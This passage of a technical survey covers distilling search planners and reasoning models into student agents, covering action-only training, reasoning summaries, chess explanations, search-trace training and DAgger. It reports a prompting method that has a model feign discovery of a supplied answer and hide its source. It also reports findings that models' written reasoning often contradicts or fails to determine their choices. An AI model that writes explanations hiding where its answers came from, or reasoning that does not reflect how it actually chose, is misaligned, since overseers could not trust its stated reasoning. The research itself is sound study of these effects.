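Training on the teacher's actions alone can also be enough when the teacher follows a simple rule. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied multi-armed bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown average rewards. In one version, the model reads a list of the buttons it has pressed and the rewards it received, then picks the next button. The expert was UCB, the rule behind the UCT formula in tree search. Regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, was similar for models that cloned only the expert's actions and models that also cloned its reasoning.

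Before training, reasoning did lead the models to explore more. With ten options and 50 steps, the untrained Gemma 2 models tried only about 25% of the options when they answered directly. With chain of thought, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. The written reasoning probably added little to cloning because the prompt already contains all the inputs to UCB, and the same short calculation gives the right action at every step, which is true of few agent tasks.

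### Training with an empty reasoning block

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested action-only training on long agent tasks. Their teachers are reasoning models without an external planner, so any comparison of options happens in the reasoning trace. The providers of the strongest models hide that trace and return at most a summary, so a developer gets only the teacher's actions and perhaps a sentence or two about each.

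A reasoning model writes its trace in a reasoning block between an opening and a closing marker. For action-only training, Kopiczko and colleagues put both markers in each example with nothing between them, followed by the teacher's action. The loss covers only the action, so the student isn't trained to leave the block empty. When the student later runs as an agent, the software supplies only the opening marker, and the student fills the block with its own reasoning before it acts. The skill learned without reasoning carries over to this format, an effect Kopiczko and colleagues call cross-format transfer.

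The training loss has two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{actions}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} KL\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c_j) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_j)\big)$$

The first part is the behaviour-cloning loss, averaged over the tokens of the teacher's actions. The second part, called replay, penalises the student $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from the predictions of its untrained version $\pi_0$. It uses $M$ tokens of text that $\pi_0$ wrote in response to mathematics and general chat prompts, and $c_j$ is the text before token $j$. The replay text must come from outside the task. When it came from AppWorld, the benchmark of phone-app errands, the action-only student scored 7.3% on that benchmark both before and after training.

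The students were two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. The teachers were Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with a visible trace, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose trace is hidden. All scores are percentages of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and teacher | Student | Before training | Full reasoning | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
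| AppWorld, Qwen | 4B | 7.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | 34.5 | 60.7 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 32B | 11.5 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 60.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | 4B | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | 32B | 5.8 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 69.3 |
| AppWorld, Luna | 4B | 7.3 | – | 35.1 | 48.2 | 89.3 |
| AppWorld, Luna | 32B | 11.5 | – | 44.4 | 59.1 | 89.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Luna | 4B | 2.7 | – | 18.0 | 27.8 | 88.2 |
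| SWE-bench Verified, Luna | 32B | 5.8 | – | 27.8 | 35.2 | 88.2 |

Training on actions alone improved the student in all eight settings, and the gains were largest with Luna as the teacher. The comparison of teachers is fair on AppWorld, where each supplied 270 recorded runs. But on SWE-bench Verified, Luna supplied 2,970 successful runs, while Qwen supplied 250 unfiltered ones. Each Luna result on that benchmark also comes from a single training run.

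The summaries condense the teacher's reasoning for each turn. Summaries of the Qwen teacher's reasoning have at most two sentences and average 26 tokens on AppWorld, compared with 124 for the full reasoning. Adding summaries nearly doubled the smaller student's score on AppWorld, from 17.9% to 34.5%, and nearly tripled its score on SWE-bench Verified. With the Qwen teacher, the larger student gained only 4.4 percentage points on AppWorld, which is within the variation between training runs. Summaries also beat full reasoning in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only for the smaller student on SWE-bench Verified.

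Kopiczko and colleagues placed the summary after the empty reasoning block and before the action, and the smaller student scored 34.5% on AppWorld. With the same summaries inside the block, it scored only 23.4%, because the student learned to reason in two sentences. A summary placed after the block affects what the student learns about the action without replacing its own reasoning. The trained student never wrote such a summary when it ran as an agent, presumably because its reasoning block was never empty.

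By contrast, OpenAI found in November 2026 that students trained on exact reasoning traces did better at coding and defensive security than students trained on high-level summaries (*Combatting adversarial distillation*, reported in O'Shei (2026), *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Kopiczko and colleagues also found that full traces did better, by 29.2% to 23.4%, when their summaries were placed inside the reasoning block.

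All of these students still reason before acting, though training shortened their reasoning. On AppWorld, the smaller student's median reasoning block was 541 tokens before training, 219 after training on actions, 70 after training on full reasoning, and 49 after training on actions and summaries. The Qwen teacher's median was 66. The student trained on full reasoning also picked up the teacher's phrasing, opening 85% of its early reasoning blocks with "The user wants", while the action-only student kept its own phrasing. On the first turn of a task, when there is the most to plan, the action-only student still wrote a median of 4,601 tokens, almost as many as before training.

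Action-only training can also fail because of small details in the data. Besides its hidden reasoning, a teacher often writes a visible sentence announcing or explaining its next step. Kopiczko and colleagues removed this text from the examples. When they left it in, action-only training lowered the smaller student's AppWorld score below the untrained model's, to 4.6% with the Qwen teacher and 5.6% with Luna. A developer who trains on everything a closed model returns could therefore end up with a worse agent.

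### Explaining an engine's best line

A chess engine's search compares positions and returns moves and scores, with no reasoning to summarise in words. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) paired the engine Stockfish with a language model to turn the engine's results into explanations. Their student, C1, is a 4-billion-parameter language model that solves chess puzzles by writing a short analysis and then giving the first move of the solution.

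Stockfish first finds the best line in a chess puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then receives the position, that line, and hints about the puzzle's difficulty and tactical themes, such as a fork or a pin. It must write an analysis of four to ten sentences that steers towards Stockfish's line as if it had not been given the solution. It must not mention the engine or reveal that anyone supplied the answer. Tang and colleagues call this feigned discovery prompting. They want the student to learn how to arrive at a move, and a text that starts from the answer would not show that.

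The student's only input is the position, written as a list of pieces and legal moves. Before training, it solved almost no puzzles. Fine-tuning on 39,000 puzzles with explanations raised its accuracy to 40.9%. Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new puzzles and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The reward depended only on whether the final move matched Stockfish's. This second stage raised accuracy to 48.1%.

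| Model | Puzzles solved | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 12,193 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 3,182 |
| C1 | 48.1% | 178 |
| C1 before reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 188 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.8% | 6,418 |

C1 solved 28.6 percentage points fewer puzzles than GPT-5, a 2025 model, but used about 1/69 as many tokens. This is a good result for a language model that writes less than a paragraph, but a modest one for a chess program. Chessformer's policy solved 93.5% of a different set of puzzles without writing anything.

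Tang and colleagues describe C1 as surpassing its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the explanations. The moves came from Stockfish, which can solve nearly all such puzzles, and C1 remains far behind it. Gemini was explaining moves it often could not have found itself, so its own puzzle score did not limit C1's.

C1's overall lead over Gemini 3 Flash also came from only one of the two groups of puzzles in the test set. The set has 500 puzzles chosen to cover 20 tactical themes and 400 chosen to cover four levels of difficulty. C1 led by 53.6% to 38.0% on the first group, but Gemini 3 Flash led by 44.3% to 41.3% on the second. Tang and colleagues had balanced C1's training data by theme, which may have helped it on the themed puzzles.

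To see which parts of the recipe mattered, they trained versions of the student on about 8,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

| Training data | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe, one best line | 20.1% |
| Several candidate lines | 17.6% |
| No hints about themes | 17.3% |
| No feigned discovery | 16.3% |
| Explanations by Gemini 3 Pro | 22.8% |

Using only the best line beat using several lines by 2.5 percentage points. Tang and colleagues attribute this to puzzles having a single good move, so the other lines mostly distract the model that writes the analysis. This seems at odds with Hex, where Anthony and colleagues' network learned more from the whole visit distribution than from the top move. But the Hex network received the search's preferences as exact numbers, while C1 receives them only after another model has turned them into prose. Hex positions, and many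 agent tasks, may also have several reasonable actions, which makes information about alternatives more useful.

These differences are small for a test of 900 puzzles, where sampling error alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of nearly two points. They are at most weak evidence for preferring one line. More data had a much clearer effect, raising accuracy from 20.1% to 29.7% with 16,000 examples and to 40.9% with 39,000. All of these training sets included explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how well the same student would have done with Stockfish's moves alone.

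### Whether an explanation describes the search

For each of C1's training explanations, Stockfish found the move by searching through positions, and Gemini already had the move when it wrote the explanation. A reader can check the explanation's claims about the board, such as whether a knight attacks the queen. But the explanation doesn't describe how Stockfish found the move, such as which alternatives it searched or why it rejected them.

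An explanation can help a student even if it is not a true account of the teacher's reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3.6-27B explain each of the teacher's actions from the task, the latest observation and the action itself, without access to the original reasoning. On AppWorld, the smaller student scored 29.0% with these explanations, 34.5% with summaries of the real reasoning and 17.9% with neither. The explanations written afterwards gave about two thirds of the benefit of the summaries. The remaining 5.5 points may come from information in the real reasoning that nobody can reconstruct from the action, although that gap is not large compared with the variation between training runs.

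The student model, C1, writes its analysis before its move, so the analysis could guide the choice, even though the texts it learned from were written to explain moves already chosen. Tang and colleagues use move accuracy as a proxy for the quality of this reasoning. They also suspect that the explanations of hard puzzles fail to capture the underlying logic, because reinforcement learning helped on easier puzzles but lowered accuracy on expert ones from 26% to 22%. That drop could be chance, since there were only 100 expert puzzles.

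Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, show that accuracy can be a poor proxy for sound reasoning. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on chess analyses built from Stockfish's results with a fixed template, in a form that a program can check. Each analysis gives a likely continuation and a chance of winning for each of the top three moves, then concludes with the best one. Kim and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning in two ways. One rewarded the chosen move and the correct output format. The other also checked the claims in the analysis against the rules of chess and Stockfish's results.

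The table shows how often the model found the best move, and how often it chose the move that its own analysis gave the highest chance of winning.

| Model and training | Best move found | Choice agrees with analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, analyses only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then reward for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, analyses only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
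| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then reward for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |

With a reward for the move alone, both models more than doubled their accuracy, but their analyses got worse. The Llama model's choice contradicted its own figures in nearly 70% of positions, so the written comparison cannot have decided the move in those positions. Checking the claims restored agreement between the moves and the figures without lowering accuracy. C1's reinforcement learning also rewarded only the move, though Tang and colleagues kept a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier, supervised version of the model.

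The bandit experiments show a similar gap between reasoning and action in models that had no such training. Schmied and colleagues found that 87% of the Gemma 2 models' rationales were correct. Even with a correct rationale, though, the models chose the greedy action, the best of those they had already tried, 64% of the time.

Agreement between an analysis and a move also does not prove that the analysis determined the move. A model could settle on a move early, then write figures that favour it, and it would pass Kim and colleagues' consistency test every time. Checking the figures against Stockfish makes this harder, because the figures must also be accurate. Testing whether the analysis determines the move would take a different experiment, such as altering the analysis partway through and seeing whether the move changes.

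## Training on the record of a search

A search trace is a written record of everything a planner tried, including the branches it abandoned. The methods in the previous section discard this record, but a developer can instead train a student to write one before it answers. A student trained on whole searches might learn to try an option, recognize that it fails and go back, because the traces include examples of what to do after a bad move. The student still writes out its reasoning, usually at length, so it counts as a fast policy only because no outside program runs the search.

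### From a tree to text

The usual test case is Countdown, a number puzzle from a television game show. The player combines the given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, and must use each number once. Take the numbers 2, 5 and 6 and the target 20. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, might begin by multiplying 6 by 5. That leaves 30 and 2, which cannot make 20, so the search returns to the start and subtracts 2 from 6 instead. Written out, the search looks like this:

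1. Numbers 2, 5, 6. Target 20.
2. Try 6 × 5 = 30. Numbers left: 2, 30.
3. 30 + 2 = 32, 30 − 2 = 28, 30 × 2 = 60, 30 ÷ 2 = 15. No match.
4. Go back to 2, 5, 6.
5. Try 6 − 2 = 4. Numbers left: 4, 5.
6. 4 × 5 = 20. Target reached.

Lines 1, 5 and 6 form the clean solution. Lines 2 to 4 record the dead end and the return from it. The text lists positions in the order the search visited them, so neighbouring lines can belong to different branches of the tree.

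The student trains on this text by behaviour cloning, so it copies every step of the search program as well as its result.

### Mazes, number puzzles and Sokoban

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues tried this with small image-processing networks in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022). Their teacher solved grid mazes by breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start one step at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the path back to find the first move. They saved a snapshot of the map after every expansion, with the visited cells marked. They then trained the student to produce each snapshot from the one before, up to the last, which contains the move.

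On mazes with new layouts, this student succeeded 100% of the time. A student that had cloned only the moves scored 0% in the larger mazes, although it was nearly perfect on the mazes it had trained on. Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict the snapshots as a side task, separately from its move, which did not help in the larger mazes either. The record seems to have helped because the student used it to choose its move.

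For a set of miniature Atari games, Yang and colleagues used MCTS as the teacher. Here they did not record the whole search, because its full state is hard to capture. They kept only the best sequence of moves and the screen at its end, and the student predicted these backwards, from the final screen to the present move. This version is closer to the methods of the previous section, but it still beat cloning the moves alone in every game.

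In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) later trained a language model with 250 million parameters from scratch on search traces for 500,000 Countdown puzzles with four numbers each. They generated the traces with twelve variants of depth-first and breadth-first search. The traces record the current numbers, the operations tried, the returns and the checks against the target, but not the heuristic scores that guided the search. Gandhi and colleagues left out the scores because they expected a model to form its own version of whatever the text omits and improve it with training.

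Only 57% of the traces reached the target, and the training set included the failures. The student trained on these traces solved 51.3% of new puzzles. An identical model trained on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles solved 25.7%, even though it had seen far more solved puzzles. The student scored slightly below the average of the search programs it had copied, but the programs' arithmetic was exact, while the student did its own and made about two errors per trace.

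Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, recorded more of the search. Their teacher was $A^*$, an algorithm that always expands the position with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Each line of a maze trace gives an operation, a cell's coordinates and both costs. Students that learned to write the traces found the best route more often than larger students trained on solutions alone, even with a tenth as many training examples. For more than 90% of the test mazes, they reproduced a trace of thousands of tokens without an error. Further training on shorter traces turned one of these students into Searchformer, which found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

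### Traces against repeated guessing

Gandhi and colleagues' two students used very different amounts of computation. One wrote a short solution, while the other could explore for thousands of tokens. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared a solution-only student with a trace student at equal computation. They let the solution-only student make many independent attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was right.

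On Countdown, the solution-only student now did consistently better, but the trace student did better on hard Sudoku grids, which start with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. Qin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers needs three operations, so a fresh attempt takes little computation. A hard Sudoku needs about sixty entries, and starting again presumably discards many correct ones.

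The Countdown result is a weaker argument against training on traces than it first appears, at least if the goal is a fast policy, because picking the right attempt out of many requires an outside check, which amounts to a simple planner. That check is trivial in Countdown, but an agent that has just messaged a seller about a duplicate order cannot draw another sample and keep the better one.

### Length

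A search tree grows much faster than its solution. A Countdown problem with four numbers has 6 possible pairs at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, with 4 operations for each pair, which gives 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible paths. A fifth number multiplies this by 40, to 46,080, but lengthens the solution by only one step. Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers because traces for five can run to 60,000 tokens, and their model could handle only 4,096 at a time. Even with four numbers, one of their example traces includes 31 attempted operations, though the solution needs only three.

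According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), Stream of Search used heuristics to keep its search traces short enough for the model, and these searches solved fewer puzzles than exhaustive ones would have.

Another remedy is to drop or simplify the problems that produce long traces. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) discarded every training problem with a trace above 16,000 tokens. They also removed two of the four boxes from each Sokoban level, because searching the original levels could take more than 5,000 expansions. Both changes exclude the problems that need the most search, which may be the ones where a student can learn the most from the planner.

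Long traces take a lot of computation after training as well, because the work of a transformer's attention grows with the square of the text's length. But some of the text is unnecessary. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of each Countdown search, the student evidently did that step internally, and it then performed comparably to the solution-only student.

### Dead ends count as much as good steps

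The loss for trace training averages over all tokens. In the 31-operation example, 28 operations lie off the path to the solution, so most of the training signal comes from predicting wrong turns. The student learns to make mistakes and then correct them, even where it could have avoided them.

Qin and colleagues found this pattern by counting how many dead ends each student reached before it solved a puzzle. The trace student's count rose and fell with that of the depth-first search it had copied, and the two tended to solve the same puzzles. The solution-only student needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved, far fewer than the search needed.

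Copying also limits the student to roughly the teacher's success rate. The depth-first search solved 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and students trained on its traces performed about equally well at sizes from 3 million to 144 million parameters, because even the small ones were close to that limit. On Sudoku, where the teacher solved at least 97% of the grids, students trained on traces kept improving as they got larger. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped on Countdown, but the student still did worse than the one trained on solutions.

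The benefit of training on dead ends appears once training stops rewarding exact imitation. Qin and colleagues trained both students further on the same puzzles, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The trace student rose to nearly 70% on Countdown, well above its teacher's 57%, and its searches became less like the teacher's. The solution-only student's first-attempt accuracy rose to just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that further ones added little.

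Gandhi and colleagues saw a smaller gain of five or six percentage points from further training on correctness. Their improved students also solved about 36% of the training puzzles on which the recorded search had failed, but only about 4% of those that none of the twelve strategies could solve. A student that has copied a mediocre search may therefore be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than its score suggests.

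### Losing the shape of the tree

In the small Countdown puzzle, line 4 records which position the search returned to. Many traces leave this out, and ordinary reasoning text usually marks a change of direction only with a remark about trying something else. Without line 4, the student has to infer from line 5 that the 30 is gone and the original numbers are back, which is easy after one dead end but much harder after fifty.

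Kang and colleagues measured the effect by writing the same searches in two formats. The first numbers every position and begins each step with what they call a parent pointer, the number of the position that the step extends. The second lists only the action and the resulting position. They trained the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on each format, first by cloning and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans and short searches.

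The tasks were Blocks World (restacking blocks into a target arrangement), finding a route across a grid with obstacles, and the simplified Sokoban. An expansion is one step of the search, so fewer expansions are better.

| Task and training | Solved, no pointers | Solved, pointers | Expansions, no pointers | Expansions, pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, cloning | 90.0% | 89.6% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
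| Blocks World, then reinforcement learning | 97.3% | 100.0% | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Grid, cloning | 90.6% | 95.2% | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Grid, then reinforcement learning | 94.9% | 100.0% | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| Sokoban, cloning | 74.8% | 85.6% | 68.2 | 73.3 |
| Sokoban, then reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 89.6% | 63.5 | 52.8 |

After cloning, pointers made the most difference in Sokoban, where searches are long, and none in Blocks World, where they are short. Pointers made searches more efficient only after reinforcement learning.

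Most of the early gain came from the last step, in which the student reads the plan off its own trace. Without pointers, the cloned Sokoban student failed on 25.2% of tasks, and in 81% of those failures its search had found a route to the goal but it then wrote a wrong plan. With pointers, it failed on 14.4%, and 54% of those failures were of this kind. As a share of all tasks, failures to read off the plan fell from about 20% to 8%, while failures of the search itself rose slightly, from about 5% to 7%. These figures are approximate because the two formats needed somewhat different tests for whether a search had succeeded, but they suggest that the student had learned to search about equally well from both formats and often could not recover the route from a trace without pointers.

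### Steps the student cannot work out

A planner gets much of its information from outside, such as from a simulator that gives the exact result of each move, but the student has to produce all of it as text. In Sokoban, Kang and colleagues compared their students with a conventional search in which the same language model scored one candidate move at a time and a simulator carried out the moves. The search solved 99.1% of the puzzles, and the best student solved 89.6%. When software prevented that student from writing illegal moves, it solved 98.9% with fewer expansions than the conventional search, so illegal moves must have caused most of its failures.

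A trace can also be impossible to learn because it omits something. The grid search ranked moves by their distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the top-ranked move ran into a wall, the search took the next one. When the traces left out these blocked moves, the student failed to learn a valid search from either format. Kang and colleagues suggest that the student could no longer match the order of the moves to any ranking. Adding a line for each blocked move solved the problem.

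Lehnert and colleagues built their traces so that the student could always predict the next token from the text before it. The costs in an $A^*$ trace meet this condition because they are short sums over coordinates, but the values in MCTS often do not. In the duplicate-order example, the planner used its eleventh trial on the help pages because they had the highest UCT score. To imitate that choice by the same rule, a student would have to count the trials and compute logarithms and square roots as it wrote. The 0.9 that the trial returned is a worse problem, because a model assigned that score to a situation the planner had already reached. A student that writes the score without reaching that situation can only guess.

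Leaving the scores out, as Stream of Search did, removes the guesswork but also removes the stated reason for each choice of branch.

### Small students and long traces

In puzzles, model size has not been the main obstacle to learning long traces. Lehnert and colleagues' smallest student trained on traces had 15 million parameters and clearly outperformed a 175-million-parameter student trained only on solutions. However, these networks learned only mazes, and their traces used a tiny vocabulary and followed fixed rules on every line.

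Reasoning in ordinary prose can be harder for a small student to learn from. In Kopiczko and colleagues' tests on software repairs, the Qwen teacher's full reasoning helped the larger student much more than the smaller one, which did slightly better with the actions alone. On errands in phone apps, however, the smaller student learned a lot from full reasoning, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the student's size. This is probably because reasoning about a large code repository draws on knowledge the smaller model lacks, whereas a maze trace contains almost everything the student needs. The traces came from a reasoning model rather than a tree search, so these results are only indirect evidence about search traces.

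### A web agent trained on actions or traversals

*EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on a GPT-4o agent, using 234 tasks on a mock classified-advertisements site from the VisualWebArena benchmark. The planner was MCTS with two additions. It stored notes on its worst mistakes and looked them up in later tasks. To score a page, it prompted the model to write arguments for and against the page being promising, then judge between them.

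Yu and colleagues ran this planner on the site and selected 65 runs that it rated as likely successes. They used the runs in two ways:

- *Action cloning.* The student learns the actions that the planner finally chose, with no trace of the search.
- *Traversal cloning.* The student learns the order in which the planner explored the pages, including the returns, up to the point where it first reached the best action. An estimated value accompanies each action.

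Traversals are long, so they removed every run whose traversal had more than 20 actions. This left 35 for traversal cloning.

Exploring in Countdown only means writing more text, whereas the traversal-trained web agent explores by taking actions on a website. In one task, it searched for a coffee maker with a touch screen, got a sofa as the top result, and went back to filter by category instead. This works on a mock site, but on a real one some explored actions would have lasting effects.

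The table gives success across all 234 tasks and token use relative to the untrained agent limited to five actions. Agents in every row except the first could take up to 20 actions.

| Agent | Training runs | Tasks solved | Tokens | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, up to 5 actions | – | 22.2% | 1.0 | – |
| Untrained | – | 22.2% | 2.4 | – |
| Planner | – | 32.1% | 9.6 | – |
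| Action cloning | 65 | 31.2% | 2.5 | 91% |
| Traversal cloning | 35 | 27.8% | 3.6 | 57% |

The planner improved on the untrained agent by 9.9 percentage points. Action cloning kept 9.0 points of that gain (91%), and traversal cloning kept 5.6 (57%). Yu and colleagues' headline figure for traversal cloning, 87% of the planner's performance, is its score of 27.8 divided by the planner's 32.1. By the same measure, the untrained agent had 69% of the planner's performance.

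The token figures also depend on the baseline. Traversal cloning used 2.7 times fewer tokens than the planner but 1.5 times as many as the untrained agent with the same limit on actions. Action cloning used only slightly more than the untrained agent.

On these totals, action cloning is both better and cheaper. But the 234 test tasks include the ones the students trained on. Both students solved 80% of their training tasks, while on unseen tasks action cloning solved 12.4% and traversal cloning 18.6%. The percentages correspond to these counts, which add up to the overall scores:

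| Student | Training tasks solved | Unseen tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action cloning | 52 of 65 | 21 of 169 | 73 of 234 |
| Traversal cloning | 28 of 35 | 37 of 199 | 65 of 234 |

More than two thirds of the action-cloned student's successes were on tasks it had trained on, so its 91% is weak evidence of how much of the planner's skill would carry over to new tasks. Measuring this would require the planner's score on the unseen tasks alone, but Yu and colleagues report only its overall score.

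Traversal cloning's advantage on unseen tasks, 18.6% against 12.4%, is also less certain than it looks, because the two students' unseen sets differ. Traversal cloning's set of 199 tasks includes 30 that action cloning had trained on and traversal cloning had not, because their traversals were too long. These 30 may be easier than the rest, since the planner had rated its runs on them as likely successes. If the traversal-cloned student solved 16 of them, then each student solved 21 of the other 169.

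A separate plot avoids this problem by including only the 169 tasks that neither student had trained on. On these tasks, both students outperform the untrained agent when allowed more actions, and traversal cloning benefits more from a higher limit. This supports Yu and colleagues' view that the traversals taught something about exploring. A cleaner experiment would train both students on the same 35 tasks and test them on the rest.

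Training a version without the value estimates would also help. The planner needed three rounds of argument and judgement for each estimate, while the student has to write it down at once. Traversal cloning may fall short partly because of this and partly because it had only 35 examples.

### Writing a search and choosing by one

A model can write text that looks like a search and still choose its answer in some other way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for this in general-purpose reasoning models, not in students trained to imitate a search program. The models played four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The 14 models with fully visible reasoning produced 9,696 traces, and GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered.

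Chen and colleagues then tested which of two formulas better predicted the chosen move from the tree. The whole-tree formula scored the positions at the ends of the branches and carried the scores back to the first move, assuming that each side picks its best reply. The other, which they call myopic, scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. In an invented example, move A leads to a position worth 0.7, which the opponent's best reply cuts to 0.2, while move B leads to a position worth 0.5, which the best reply cuts to 0.4. The whole-tree formula picks B and the myopic one picks A.

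The myopic formula predicted better for every model that could be fitted. When the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the myopic formula was right on 1,236 turns and the whole-tree formula on 512. Earlier research on people playing the same game had found the opposite.

This alone does not prove that the models ignored their lookahead, because both formulas score positions in the same simple way, based mainly on partial rows of pieces, and the models may evaluate distant positions differently. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again. When they removed the concluding paragraphs and everything about the chosen move, the choice changed in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs on the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well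 reduced this by at most 2.1 percentage points. The reasoning therefore affected the choice, but the deeper lookahead had almost no influence.

Whether this applies to students trained on search traces probably depends on the task. In Countdown or a maze, a trace that reaches the target already contains the answer, and the student only has to copy out the path. In Kang and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, students often got even that wrong. In a game or a web task, the branches end in better and worse positions, and the student has to use those differences to compare the possible first moves. Training on the trace rewards the student for writing the branches whether or not it makes that comparison. Yu and colleagues' web agent wrote a value with each action, but we can't tell from its success rate whether the values guided what it did next.

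Models can also revise a choice without writing out a search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in its internal activations instead of in text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another, and it was right more often on those questions than on the rest.

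## Teaching on the student's own attempts

A cloned student's mistakes take it into situations missing from its teacher's records, where it is more likely to err again. Suppose a cloned agent handling the duplicate order opens an article on returns instead of one on cancellations. If the planner never opened that article, the records contain no example of what to do next. Search traces do include backtracking from bad branches, but only from branches the planner explored, and the student may make different mistakes.

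### How errors compound

If the student errs on 1% of steps and any error makes the task fail, it completes about 82% of 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰) and 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation assumes the error rate stays at 1%. When the task continues after an error, a cloned student faces unfamiliar situations, where its error rate can be much higher.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which two of them had proved earlier. Let $T$ be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. The expert is $\pi^*$, and $\epsilon$ is the student's chance of disagreeing with the expert in situations that the expert visits. Then

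$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The factor of $T^2$ arises because the student has $T$ chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil every remaining step. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost could be as high as 10. If each error affected only its own step, the maximum would be 0.1.

This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, a student predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. It errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it has to continue from its own predictions, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items.

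Language-model agents drift in this way too. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) converted agents' attempts into numerical vectors and found that the mismatch with the training data grew as an attempt went on. The drift can start when an agent looks for a software bug in the wrong file, for example.

### DAgger

DAgger, the interleaved training that Guo and colleagues used in Atari games, addresses this drift. After a first round of cloning, the student performs the task, the expert labels each situation the student reaches with the action the expert would take, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. The developer repeats this process and keeps the version of the student that does best in validation.

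The expert can also take some of the actions during the student's attempts, since a weak early student may reach situations that a better one would never see. But Ross and colleagues found that letting the student take every action after the first round often worked best.

With enough rounds, at least one version of the student satisfies

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the student's type could achieve on the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and $u = 2$, the middle term is 0.2 instead of the earlier 10.

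The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from the student's mistakes. An agent that has opened the wrong article can go back, so $u$ is small. If the agent has irreversibly cancelled the wrong order, the expert may be unable to save the task. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee also grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

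From the start, DAgger was used to distill a planner. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, on the game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planner and the student saw only features of the image.

Researchers have since adapted DAgger to language-model agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed the student's and teacher's turns within the same attempt, then trained the student on the teacher's responses. They report consistent gains for software-engineering agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Lauffer and colleagues had the student start each attempt and the expert finish it. This shows the student a complete recovery, but the situations after the handover are again ones the expert reached.

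### Scoring every token

In on-policy distillation, the student also makes the attempts, but the teacher scores each token the student wrote instead of supplying a corrected action. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company in October 2025, describes four steps:

1. Load a teacher whose token probabilities the developer can read.
2. Have the student attempt a task, and record the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
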